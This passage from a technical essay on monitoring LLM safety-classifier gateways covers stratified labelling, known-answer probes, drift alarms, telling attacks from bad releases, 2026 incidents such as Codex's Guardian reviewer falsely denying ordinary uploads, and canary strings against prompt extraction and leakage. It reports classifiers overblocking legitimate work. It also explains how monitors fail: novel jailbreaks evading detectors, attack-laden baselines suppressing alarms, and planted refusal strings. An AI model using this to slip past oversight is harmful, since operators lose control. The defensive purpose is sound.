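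The best allocation gives more than four-fifths of the labels to items that the judge did not flag. Reviewers find more problems among the flagged items, but the unflagged items are so numerous that most of the uncertainty comes from them. A sample allocated this way is about as precise as 7,000 labels drawn at random.

Even so, finding nothing in 1,650 unflagged items is compatible with up to about 177 misses among them, which would mean a catch rate of only 67%. Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of labels, but it can't rule out that the gateway and the judge both miss many of the same items.

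The calculation also assumes that the finds are independent. If all 14 came from one attacker's script, the operator would learn little from them about other attacks. Uber limits how many examples one source can contribute to a sample, so that one busy attacker does not dominate it.

### Known-answer probes

Labels for real traffic arrive hours or days late. Known-answer probes can reveal errors much sooner because the operator already knows the correct verdict. The operator sends these probes through the live system on a schedule, and the gateway should block the harmful ones and allow the harmless ones.

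The antivirus industry has had something similar since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-character program that most scanners treat as a virus by agreement. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to the dustbin in your office to see whether the smoke detector works. Gateway tests should also be safe to run. A harmful probe that asks the assistant to cancel an order should name a dummy order, because if the gateway fails, the assistant may well cancel it.

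EICAR also supplies the file in a zip archive, and that archive inside a second one, to test how many layers a scanner opens. An operator can likewise put the same injected instruction in a user message, a retrieved document and a tool result. If the gateway blocks only the instruction in the user message, it is probably not checking the other two channels.

*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, warns that detecting the file shows that a scanner is installed and "awake", but not that it is properly configured or can detect any real virus. Scanners recognise the file by its exact text, which requires no general ability to detect malware. Testing a gateway with only one harmful probe has the same weakness, since the gateway could block that probe with a single entry in a list of forbidden strings.

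The operator learns more from a varied set of probes. Suppose the gateway receives 20 different harmful probes an hour and normally blocks 90% of them. It would block 12 or fewer by chance about once every 100 days. If the catch rate fell to 45%, it would block 12 or fewer in 94% of hours. So if a vendor's update halves the catch rate just as attacks double, the block rate stays flat, but the probes will almost certainly reveal the fault within an hour.

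The probes show a fall in the catch rate only if the classifier has become worse at catching the probes. If the catch rate halves because attackers have switched to a new technique, the gateway will still block 18 of the 20 old probes. Piet and colleagues show how much catch rates can differ between familiar and new attacks. Their best detector caught 99.7% of the human-written jailbreaks in their dataset while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, so probes taken from those jailbreaks would have made it look nearly perfect. They then tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that it had not been trained on. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

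Harmless probes are good at detecting a gateway that has started to block everything, but poor at detecting small changes in the false-block rate. If that rate doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%, 20 ordinary harmless probes an hour will produce only one extra block about every six hours. Borderline questions such as "How do I kill a frozen app?" are more useful, because the classifier is likely to start blocking them first.

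Attackers can also abuse fixed public probes. A virus called Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR text, and according to AMTSO many scanners at first identified it as the harmless test file. EICAR and the antivirus companies then tightened the definition, so that a file longer than 128 characters no longer counts as the test file.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a fixed string that triggers a refusal, so that developers could test how their applications respond to one. Frichette points out on the security site Hacking the Cloud that an attacker who can plant the string anywhere in a model's context can make the model refuse until someone clears that context. Operators should therefore keep their probes private and change them regularly. The gateway should also treat probes like any other request, since an attacker who learned what marked a request as a probe could use that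 marker to get past the checks.

### Estimating errors from inside the classifier

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to detect errors on live traffic without labelling it as it arrives. A language-model classifier computes thousands of internal numbers before it outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Some of them may contain information about the operator's policy that its verdict doesn't use.

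The method takes these numbers at the moment of the verdict (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-Guard-3) and feeds them to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. Researchers call this kind of model a linear probe, but it is unrelated to the test requests above. Sandoval and Topcu train it on examples that another language model, GPT-5-Nano, has labelled under a written policy. A verdict therefore counts as correct if it matches GPT-5-Nano's label, and those labels match human ones on 92–93% of items.

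Each verdict has its own estimator. The classifier can be wrong to allow an item only by missing harm, and wrong to block one only by flagging something harmless, so the warning signs may differ. Separate estimators did better than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons that Sandoval and Topcu ran.

In principle, this could give an operator error rates without further labels. Let *S* be the estimated probability that a verdict is correct, and let *A* equal 1 if it really is correct and 0 if not. The estimates are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts with *S* = 0.9 are correct. For each verdict *y*, it then follows that

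E[*S* | verdict = *y*] = Pr(*A* = 1 | verdict = *y*)

An operator could therefore average *S* over all allowed items to estimate the share of allows that are correct. But this works only if the estimates are calibrated to current traffic, and a new kind of attack can destroy that calibration just when the operator most needs a reliable average.

Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge this, so their alarm relies on more modest counts. For each verdict, it counts the items whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5 and those for which it is below 0.95. It compares these counts with the rates in 2,000 clean items and adds up the evidence of an increase, much as a CUSUM chart does.

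To test the alarm, they simulated ten attack campaigns against Llama-Guard-3. Each campaign used a category of harm that they had left out of the estimators' training data. Its share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items, and they repeated each campaign ten times. They also ran two other monitors on the same traffic. One compares the distribution of scores in a recent window with the distribution on clean traffic, and the other counts low-confidence items:

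| Monitor | Campaign runs detected | Median attack share at first alarm | Clean streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Score-distribution test | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| Low-confidence count | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

The low-confidence count failed because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the data used to set its threshold to 7.3% in the clean traffic that followed. This harmless increase was enough to trigger a false alarm every time.

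Regime-Conditional Verification gave the earliest alarms, but I don't think it was clearly the best method. It raised 14 false alarms on 90 clean streams, which is within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu allowed when they set the thresholds. But our gateway handles the equivalent of nearly 13 such streams a day, so at the same rate the method would raise about two false alarms every day. The score-distribution test raised no false alarms, though it needed a slightly larger attack to detect one. The clean streams were all variations on a single stream, so neither false-alarm rate is very certain, but an operator who only wants an alarm should probably start with the score-distribution test, which is simpler.

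An attack share of 11.5% is also very high. In a median run, about 420 items from the campaign had arrived before the alarm, and roughly 45 to 170 of these were harmful items the classifier had missed, depending on the campaign. If harmful requests at our shop doubled from 0.5% to 1% of traffic, these results give no reason to expect an alarm. The comparison also doesn't include a plain chart of the block rate. A campaign that makes up a tenth of all traffic might well move the block rate, unless the classifier misses nearly all of it.

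The method is better supported as a way of correcting verdicts. The system reverses any verdict whose estimated probability of being correct is below one half. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had allowed, but it also increased false blocks in three of the six combinations.

After an alarm, somebody still needs labels to find out what went wrong. Sandoval and Topcu label up to 1,200 items after each alarm to retrain the estimators, plus 300 to test the result. This restored performance to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, and used a median of 600 labels across all the cases. But the retrained estimators caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 cases, so retraining added little in many of them.

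They also ran several campaigns in succession on one system, adding each to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic after a successful repair. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm at all. By then, attacks from earlier campaigns made up 43% and 54% of the baseline. Without an alarm, nobody labelled anything, so the experiment can't show whether those campaigns did any harm. An operator who updates the baseline after every incident could miss attacks in the same way, which is a good reason to keep labelling a random sample even when there are no alarms.

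All of this detection evidence comes from one classifier and simulated campaigns of single-turn English conversations. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal numbers, which hosted services generally don't provide. With only the confidence score, the corrections recovered much less of the missed harm. For Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset, the share recovered fell from 70% to 22%, because many of the classifier's errors had high confidence scores.

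### Detecting and following real drift

The Civil Comments experiment is a useful contrast because its drift was real. Xin and colleagues tracked the overall wording of the comments, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its predicted toxicity and the toxic comments that it missed. Only the measures of identity attacks and missed toxicity crossed their thresholds, and both relied on labels in the dataset. An operator could compute the other three from unlabelled traffic. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead of true labels, but they did not test this.

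They also retrained the classifier on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because it was likely to misclassify them. This raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. Retraining on a random selection with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached only 85.0%, but this difference isn't reliable evidence for choosing hard cases, because the two versions can't have been tested on the same mix of comments. The paper reports fewer misses, as a share of all comments, for the random selection (5.0% against 6.1%). On the same test comments, the version that caught a larger share of the toxic ones would also have missed fewer.

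Piet and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector could keep up with drift without new human labels. Each week they retrained it on its own labels for the latest prompts. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for a detector they never retrained. Retraining on the true labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly. It also depended on having enough human labels at the start. When they had only one week of labels instead of a month, and allowed 1% false positives, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector they didn't update. A detector that labels its own training data will label a missed attack as harmless and then train on that wrong label. For the same reason, its labels can't be used to measure its error rate.

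Their remedy for new attacks is to test what a suspicious prompt does. If a prompt draws a harmful reply, the system replaces the harmful question in it with ten others in turn and sends each version to a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the wording around the question is probably a jailbreak, even if it looks like nothing in the training data.

This method caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had drawn harmful replies in the two machine-generated attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. It also flags about 1% of harmless prompts, which would be roughly 100 an hour at our gateway. That is too many to block automatically, but reviewers could treat the flagged prompts as another stratum and label a sample.

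## Whether a sudden change is an attack or a broken classifier

Labels and probes are most useful just after an alarm, when the engineer on call has to decide what to do. Suppose our gateway, which normally blocks about 125 of its 10,000 hourly requests, blocks 300 in one hour. More people may be attacking the shop, or the classifier may have started blocking legitimate customers. The two problems call for nearly opposite responses, and the 3% block rate doesn't show which one is happening.

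### Two causes of the same spike

Normally the harmful share *p* is 0.5%, the catch rate *r* is 90% and the false-block rate *f* is 0.8%. If the classifier hasn't changed, the block-rate identity gives the harmful share that would produce the spike:

0.9 × *p* + 0.008 × (1 − *p*) = 0.03, so *p* ≈ 2.5%

If the attackers are no busier than usual, it gives the false-block rate instead:

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.995 × *f* = 0.03, so *f* ≈ 2.6%

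| Illustration, per 10,000 requests | Normal | Attack | Bad release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 45 | 222 | 45 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 80 | 78 | 255 |
| All blocks | 125 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 36% | 74% | 15% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Total traffic is little help here. An attacker could cause the spike by adding about 200 requests an hour, an increase of only 2%.

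An engineer can easily tell an attack from a broken classifier by reading a random sample of the blocked requests. Of 50 requests, about 37 would be harmful in an attack and about eight after a bad release. Either number typically varies by about three by chance, so the engineer is unlikely to confuse the two. Reading ten requests is usually enough. An engineer who calls it an attack when at least five of the ten are harmful will be wrong about 2% of the time when it is an attack and 1% of the time when it is a bad release.

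The other 40 labels help show how much has changed. If 37 of the 50 are labelled harmful, about 222 of the 300 blocks are correct, compared with the usual 45, and about 78 are false, close to the usual 80. This calculation doesn't use the catch rate, which the engineer may not trust then.

However, labels can mislead when checks are failing. If the gateway fails closed and logs each failed check as a block, timeouts on 1.8% of requests also produce 300 blocks. Most of those requests are harmless, so a reviewer would again find about 15% of the blocks correct and might wrongly blame a release. It makes sense to look at the counters that are quick to check before reading any blocked requests.

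### The order of diagnosis

The investigation starts with the traffic mix, because a change in the mix can raise the overall block rate when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the gateway serves two applications and blocks 1% of requests to a shop's assistant and 6% of requests to a coding tool that the shop's programmers use. When the coding tool accounts for 5% of traffic, the overall rate is 1.25%. If a big project pushes its share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 3%, although neither application's rate has changed. To test for this, the engineer can apply each application's current block rate to last week's traffic mix. If the result is 1.25%, the change in mix explains the spike. This first step also includes looking at the count of failed checks.

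The next step is to list any changes made shortly before the spike to the classifier's model, the policy, the blocking threshold, or any template that adds standing text to requests. Template changes are easy to overlook because the people who edit the template may not know that the gateway reads it. A release usually produces a step at the moment of deployment, and during a staged rollout the step appears only on servers with the new version. This pattern is good evidence that the release is the cause, but it is not conclusive, because an attack can happen to begin shortly after a release.

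A more direct test is to run the 300 blocked requests through the previous version. If the new release caused the change, the old version will allow roughly 175 of them. If the old version also blocks nearly all of them, the release probably isn't the cause. The test takes minutes if the operator still has the old version, but a hosted provider may have withdrawn it.

Known-answer probes show whether the classifier's behavior has changed. The scheduled harmless probes are too few to show this quickly, but an engineer can replay 1,000 stored harmless requests on demand. The classifier would normally block about eight of these, and about 26 after the bad release. If it still blocks about eight, the traffic has probably changed rather than the classifier, because of either an attack or a new legitimate use.

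The next check is where the blocks come from. Attackers often use a few accounts and many variants of one text, so during an attack the ten most-blocked accounts might produce two-thirds of all blocks, up from a normal tenth. After a bad release, the extra blocks are spread across everyone who was sending requests in that hour. A simple comparison, such as the share of five-word sequences that two requests have in common, will group the variants.

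The concentration of blocked requests among accounts can also mislead. An attacker can spread requests over hundreds of accounts. A delivery partner's faulty software that resends a blocked request every two seconds looks like an attack script. If many accounts send almost the same text, they might belong to one attacker or to customers clicking a suggested question that the marketing team added that morning.

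Classifier scores help narrow down the cause further. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and the gateway blocks at 0.8. If somebody lowers the threshold to 0.6, the distribution of scores stays the same as last week's, and the extra blocks all score between 0.6 and 0.8. A new version of the classifier tends to shift the scores of ordinary requests too. An attack doesn't change those scores but adds a separate cluster, usually of high scores and often in one category, such as prompt injection. A cluster just above the threshold is more typical of a new legitimate use. For example, if the shop starts selling kitchen knives, customers might ask which one is best for boning a leg of lamb.

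Reading 50 blocked requests takes about 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, so it comes late in the order, though a worried engineer can read ten straight away. Mixing in some allowed requests helps, since a reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged every item will tend to find reasons to justify the flags. Reviewers should also note when a block follows the written policy but the policy is out of date, as it would be for the knives. Attackers can deliberately cause false blocks, as tianpan.co warns, so harmless blocked requests don't rule out an attack.

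The last step is to look at what the gateway allowed, because blocked requests are only the part of an attack that failed. In our example, 25 harmful requests an hour get through instead of five. Many attackers reword a failed request rather than start again, so the quickest way to find their successes is to read the allowed requests from accounts that also sent blocked ones, and search the rest for near-duplicates of the blocked text. These checks miss attackers who succeeded at the first attempt, so the operator still needs a sample of all allowed traffic.

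| Cause | Timing and traffic | Known-answer probes | Accounts and text | Scores | Labelled blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Unrelated to releases | Usually normal | Few accounts, or variants of one text | New cluster, mostly high | Mostly harmful |
| Bad release | Step at deployment | Wrong verdicts increase | Spread across customers | Ordinary scores shift, or blocks gather above a lower threshold | Mostly harmless if false blocks have risen |
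| Outage, failing closed | Errors rise, often after latency | Gateway blocks both kinds | Everyone on the route | Missing | Mostly harmless |
| Outage, failing open | Errors rise, often after latency | Gateway allows both kinds | Everyone on the route | Missing | Usual mix, but fewer blocks |
| New legitimate use | One product, language or application grows | Normal | Many accounts, one topic | Cluster near the threshold | Mostly harmless |
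| Mixed causes | Signs from several rows | Depends on the mixture | Some blocks concentrated, others spread out | More than one change | Often between the extremes |

Attacks and classifier faults occur together often enough that it is worth checking for both, even after finding one plausible explanation. For example, an attack can overload the classifier, so that correct blocks and timeouts rise together. Suppose reviewers find 23 harmful requests among the 50 sampled blocks. That implies about 138 correct blocks and 162 false ones in the hour, compared with the normal 45 and 80. Both increases are larger than the sampling error of about 14 percentage points, or 42 blocks, so both are real.

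### When the block rate falls

A fall in the block rate can be more dangerous than a spike, even though it looks less urgent. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, our gateway's block rate only slips to about 0.95%, because most of its blocks were false positives, which continue. An hour with 95 blocks is still just above the lower control limit of 92. The CUSUM chart would raise an alarm in about the third hour, by which time roughly 105 harmful requests would have got through, compared with 15 at the 90% catch rate.

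At least three other causes produce the same fall:

| Illustration, per 10,000 requests | Normal | Catch rate falls to 30% | Two-thirds of attacks stop | False-block rate falls to 0.5% | 24% of checks fail open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 125 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful among 50 labelled blocks | 18 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 18 |
| Harmful probes blocked, out of 20 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Harmful requests that get through | 5 | 35 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

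Labelled blocks are much less useful when the block rate drops than when it spikes. They can show that the classifier has stopped blocking harmless customers, which is a welcome change. But they can't show whether attackers have left or the classifier has stopped catching them, because reviewers find about eight harmful requests in 50 in either case.

If the classifier itself has got worse, harmful probes can distinguish a fall in its catch rate from attackers leaving. If the attackers have switched to a technique that the probes don't cover, the operator can tell the difference only by checking the allowed traffic. Suppose the operator has the judge model from the earlier illustration, which flags 80% of the harmful requests that the classifier missed and 1% of harmless requests. After the fall in the catch rate, the judge would flag about 127 of the hour's allowed requests, and a reviewer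 would find 28 harmful ones among them. If the attackers had left, the judge would flag about 100, and the reviewer would find one or two harmful ones. Reading the flagged requests would take roughly an hour in either case.

A quicker check is whether the accounts that usually produce blocks are still sending requests. If they have stopped, the attackers have probably left. If they are still sending requests but the gateway no longer blocks them, somebody should read those requests immediately.

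A total outage is easy to see because the block rate goes to 100% or to zero, but a partial outage is harder to spot. If the gateway fails closed, failures in 1.8% of checks are enough to raise the block rate to 3%. If it fails open, nearly a quarter of checks must fail before the block rate drops to 0.95%, and by then more than three times as many harmful requests as usual are getting through. That is a good reason to rely on the failure counter instead of the block rate.

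### When the escalate rate moves

Block and escalation rates should be read together, because a policy change can move items between the two categories. If 40 of our gateway's 125 hourly blocks become escalations to a human, the block rate falls to 0.85%, but the gateway is no more permissive than before as long as no escalated item proceeds without approval. A chart of the sum of the two rates would stay flat.

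A rise in escalations can also come from an account's history rather than its current requests. OpenAI describes an extra automated check on cybersecurity and biology requests to some of its GPT-5.6 models. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the check may temporarily run on all its requests, whatever the subject, and further risky activity keeps this going longer. OpenAI says a notice about the check does not in itself mean the user has broken its rules.

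Suppose our gateway adopted a similar rule and normally escalated 100 requests an hour. One account that sends 300 requests an hour could then push the escalate rate from 1% to about 4% without sending anything harmful in that hour. Judging by the labels, the classifier would seem to have become far too suspicious, even though it still judged each request the same way. The log should therefore record whether the content or the account's history caused each escalation.

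A fall in escalations can also be a problem. An updated classifier may give more extreme scores, so fewer items land in the uncertain range. The gateway then allows or blocks difficult cases it used to escalate, without human review. If the fall in escalations matches a rise in allows, the operator should label a sample of the new allows first.

### What outsiders could tell from four incidents

Several public complaints about safety classifiers in 2026 provide test cases for this procedure, though the evidence is uneven and comes mostly from users. In two of the four cases below, the provider sent requests to a weaker model, which is an escalation rather than a block, so a chart of block rates would not have shown them.

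In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers route suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that security professionals might notice the effects while the company calibrated its classifiers.

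A week later, a subscriber reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, that Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model in a completed response. Slowness alone would have been weak evidence of rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy load at launch. The same thread quotes OpenAI as planning to add notices for rerouted users, so at that point the log was the best evidence a customer had.

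The log recorded what had happened but not why. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags can cause all of an account's requests to be rerouted, so the request in the log may not have been the one that looked suspicious. Commenters at the time blamed a bug that wrongly flagged people, and said it appeared to be fixed. Only OpenAI knew how many accounts the classifiers had flagged, what share were innocent and whether a threshold had changed.

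A company with many developers could have learned more than a single subscriber could by counting, for each account, the replies that named a different model from the one requested. If every request from a few accounts goes to the weaker model and none from the others does, the cause is probably an account-level restriction. If the mismatches are scattered across accounts, a classifier is more likely to be reacting to individual requests.

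The same distinction matters for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which drew complaints in June. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* retells a story from The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on the first turn of essentially every session. In one session, the only user input was "hello!", and the model had read no files and called no tools.

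Famulare had effectively sent a harmless known-answer probe, and it gave the wrong result. Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If sessions triggered them independently at that rate, ten triggered sessions in a row would almost never happen. The more likely explanation is something Famulare's sessions had in common, such as his account's status or standing text that the software adds to each request. He couldn't tell which from the outside, but Anthropic presumably could.

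The 5% is the share of sessions in which anything triggers the safeguards, including real misuse, so it is an upper limit on the share with a false trigger. The Executive Brief's headline wrongly describes it as a measure of harmless greetings. If a session contains 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of triggering, 5% of sessions corresponds to only about 0.26% of requests.

Anthropic also has separate measures against the development of rival models, and these measures can alter a prompt without telling the user. It expects them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would be affected. These customers would have no notices or refusals to count.

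The number of complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how many people used it. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts over 30 GitHub reports in April of the safeguards flagging apparently harmless content. This could reflect a very large problem, since few people who hit a false block report it, or a small one among a very large number of users. SC Media gives no figure from Anthropic that would settle this. It also says that complaints had been rising since October 2025, before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new model can't explain the whole increase. Growth in the number of users might explain some of it.

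The complaints also point to more than one fault. Some users had trouble with ordinary programming and structural biology, which suggests that the classifier reacts to vocabulary. Another complaint concerned prompts in Russian, so an operator would want to compare false-block rates by language. Other users had an approved exemption for security work, but it had no effect through the API. In those cases the approval seems never to reach the check, and adjusting the classifier would not fix that.

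The July incident is the clearest case of a bad release. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When an action has to run outside the sandbox, a second model can review the request in place of the user. OpenAI calls this Auto-review, and it is named Guardian in the code. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0, released on 9 July, changed the reviewer's prompt, and that the reviewer began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the old policy. Vaughan quotes its release note, which attributes the change to "a prompting regression".

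The rollback is therefore reasonably well supported, but its effects are less so. Vaughan calls the false-positive rate catastrophic without giving a figure, and for the uploads he cites only the release notes of the faulty version, which are unlikely to have described the problem. He also discusses the incident alongside complaints about a different classifier, which hides replies it flags as a cybersecurity risk. One of those complaints dates from 11 July, in the middle of the four days, so an investigator relying on timing alone would have wrongly blamed the new Guardian prompt.

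OpenAI had much better evidence available. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer and seven were denied. Suppose 5% of the reviewed actions were uploads to private repositories and the new prompt denied them all. Denials would rise from seven to about 43, or from 1% to 6% of reviewed actions. As a share of all actions, they would rise only from 0.07% to 0.43%, which could look negligible on a dashboard.

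Trębacz and colleagues also monitor user overrides and the commands that the reviewer flags most often. A list of those commands would probably have identified the uploads within hours. Counting denials alone could understate the problem, because Codex stops a session after repeated denials and a stopped session produces no further denials.

Trębacz and colleagues had already measured the reviewer on real actions that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. If OpenAI had replayed 1,000 such actions through the new prompt, including 50 ordinary uploads, the failures would have been hard to miss. Vaughan is right that no test suite can guarantee that a new prompt is an improvement, but catching this fault didn't require that guarantee. OpenAI may have had good reason to want a stricter prompt, since the April version missed about 10% of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent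 did something harmful.

Users had more evidence in this case than in the others. They could see which actions the reviewer denied, and the reviewer's code and policy are public, so they could compare the two versions. They could also rule out an outage, because Codex treats a timeout as a separate outcome from a denial, although both block the action (Vaughan, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, 2026). Codex has since made its explanations of blocks by other safeguards clearer too, in version 0.166.0 from late October (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

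### Acting on the diagnosis

During an attack, the operator should leave the classifier's settings alone at first, because the classifier is still catching 90% of the harmful requests. Limits on the accounts involved will reduce the number it misses, and the operator can require human approval for refunds until the attack ends. The operator then uses the requests that got through as new probes and training examples.

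After a bad release, the operator should roll back and find the customers whose requests the gateway wrongly blocked. Running the logged requests through the old version can identify most of them. Complaints also help if the operator can match them to verdicts. OpenAI asks users who report repeated mistaken blocks for the exact message, model, time, time zone and request ID, which is a sensible minimum for any gateway.

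During an outage, the operator should first restore the classifier or switch to a simpler check. If the gateway failed open, the operator should then run the unchecked requests through the recovered classifier, since some may have caused harm that can still be reversed. If the change comes from a new legitimate use, the operator should make a narrow change to the policy, such as permitting questions about kitchen knives in the shop's assistant. Lowering the classifier's sensitivity everywhere would also let through requests unrelated to knives.

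The expensive mistakes come from confusing an attack with a bad release. If the operator decides during the attack that the classifier is overreacting and loosens it, cutting the catch rate from 90% to 60%, about 74 more harmful requests get through each hour. If the operator instead tightens the classifier after a bad release and doubles the false-block rate, the classifier blocks another 255 harmless requests an hour. If each missed harmful request costs $20 and each false block costs $2, the first mistake costs about $1,480 an hour and the second about $510.

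Let *q* be the probability that the spike is an attack. If loosening and tightening were the only options, the operator should tighten when

*q* > cost of wrongly tightening / (cost of wrongly tightening + cost of wrongly loosening)

The threshold here is 510 / 1,990, or about 26%, so the operator should tighten even if a bad release is more likely than an attack. A business for which false blocks are expensive would have a higher threshold.

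Engineers need to estimate how likely an attack is before they consider the consequences. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) makes this point about instructions for an automated reviewer. A reviewer told to be extra careful with database migrations because they are hard to undo will tend to overstate the chance that a migration will fail. An engineer who has just read about a competitor's breach can make the same mistake and see every spike as an attack.

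There is usually time to find out which it is before responding. Reading 50 blocked requests takes 25 minutes. In that time, an attack would get about eight more harmful requests than usual past the gateway, while a bad release would block about 73 more harmless ones. At the same assumed prices, either delay would cost around $150, far less than an hour of the wrong response.

A fall in the block rate deserves the same investigation, even though nobody is complaining. If the operator assumes that attackers have left when the catch rate has dropped to 30%, an extra 30 harmful requests get through every hour, at a cost of $600. Checking a fall that turns out to be harmless takes a reviewer about an hour.

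## Canary strings in prompts and retrieved text

An operator who is mainly worried about private text getting out can plant a secret marker in that text and have software search everything that leaves the system for it. This takes less work than reading allowed requests. Nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful, because the marker should never leave the system.

Such a marker is a kind of honeytoken. Spitzner's mailing-list post *HoneyTokens* (2003) shared the idea with other researchers, describing documents, spreadsheets and web pages that no one should be touching. His longer Symantec article, *Honeytokens* (2003), credits the term to Augusto Paes de Barros. In one of its examples, a hospital adds a record for an invented patient called "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No doctor needs that record, so anyone who opens it is probably snooping. In another, a company plants an invented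 credit card number in a database and sets its network monitor to look for those 16 digits in traffic.

A canary string works like the card number, except that the operator plants it in text that a language model reads. (False credentials and documents outside the prompt are also honeytokens, but they wait for somebody to use them.)

The term "canary string" has another meaning in AI research. Benchmark creators add a fixed, published string to their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, traces the practice to the BIG-bench benchmark in 2022 and lists models that reproduce the string anyway, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A gateway's canary should be secret and unique. If an operator used the BIG-bench string, a model that had memorised it could trigger a false alarm.

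### From planting to alarm

A canary check has five steps:

1. *Generate.* The gateway draws a random string, such as 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f).
2. *Register.* It stores the string with its owner, meaning whoever is entitled to see the surrounding text, as well as the placement and the date.
3. *Insert.* It adds the string to the system prompt, a retrieved document or a customer's session memory, which is the text that the assistant carries from one message to the next.
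4. *Scan.* It searches replies, tool arguments and other outgoing text for registered strings.
5. *Alarm.* If it finds one, it compares the owner with the recipient and raises an alarm if the recipient isn't entitled to the text.

*Canary Token Injection*, the user guide to an experimental feature of this kind, rates an alarm as critical when one customer's marker appears in another customer's reply, and as medium when a marker moves between two sessions of the same customer. In both cases the system logs the alarm but still delivers the reply, because its developers put availability first. That seems the wrong choice for a shop. Blocking the reply on a false alarm would leave one customer without one reply, but delivering it on a true alarm may reveal another customer's address. By contrast, the monitor described in grith's manual, *Canary tokens*, checks outbound calls and always denies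 a call that contains a canary.

### What each placement detects

| Placement | Owner | What a hit suggests | Where to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application | Someone has extracted the operator's instructions | Replies and tool arguments |
| Retrieved document | People allowed to read the document | Retrieval has ignored or misread permissions | Assembled prompts, replies and tool arguments |
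| Session memory | One customer | Text has crossed between customers | Other customers' prompts, replies and tool arguments |

*Vigil*, an open-source scanner for prompts and replies, can also use a system-prompt canary in reverse. The operator tells the model to include the string in every reply, and the gateway removes it before the customer sees the reply. A reply that reaches the gateway without the string suggests that someone has hijacked the model's instructions. The model may also just forget the string, so a missing canary is much weaker evidence of an attack than a leaked one.

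Retrieval software usually splits a document into chunks and passes only a few to the model, so a canary in a document works only if it is in a retrieved chunk. If only one of a supplier contract's 20 chunks contains a canary and a query retrieves three chunks at random, the chance of retrieving the canary is 15%. Klu (2026), a vendor's glossary, suggests putting a different canary in each chunk, which also identifies the leaked passage.

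The gateway should also search the assembled prompt before the model receives it. If retrieval wrongly gives a customer a chunk of the supplier contract, the canary is in the prompt whether or not the model repeats it. Searching the prompt therefore detects almost every such mistake, while searching replies detects only some. The registry's list of permitted readers has to come from a source other than the retrieval system's permission labels, because if both use the same wrong label, the search will miss the mistake.

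A canary that identifies a customer belongs in the text that might leak to another customer. If it is only in the system prompt, a fault that exposes only the conversation won't reveal it. The leak may happen in the operator's shared memory or in the model provider's cache. If it happens in the provider's cache, the operator never sees the prompt that mixes customers' text and can search only the replies for the canary.

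*Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends putting canaries in data that a company sends to an outside model provider. The company then also looks for them in external logs and on internet forums, though a forum search will find only what somebody has posted publicly. If the company finds a canary, it should identify the source, work out how much has leaked and stop sending data to that model.

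### How long the string should be

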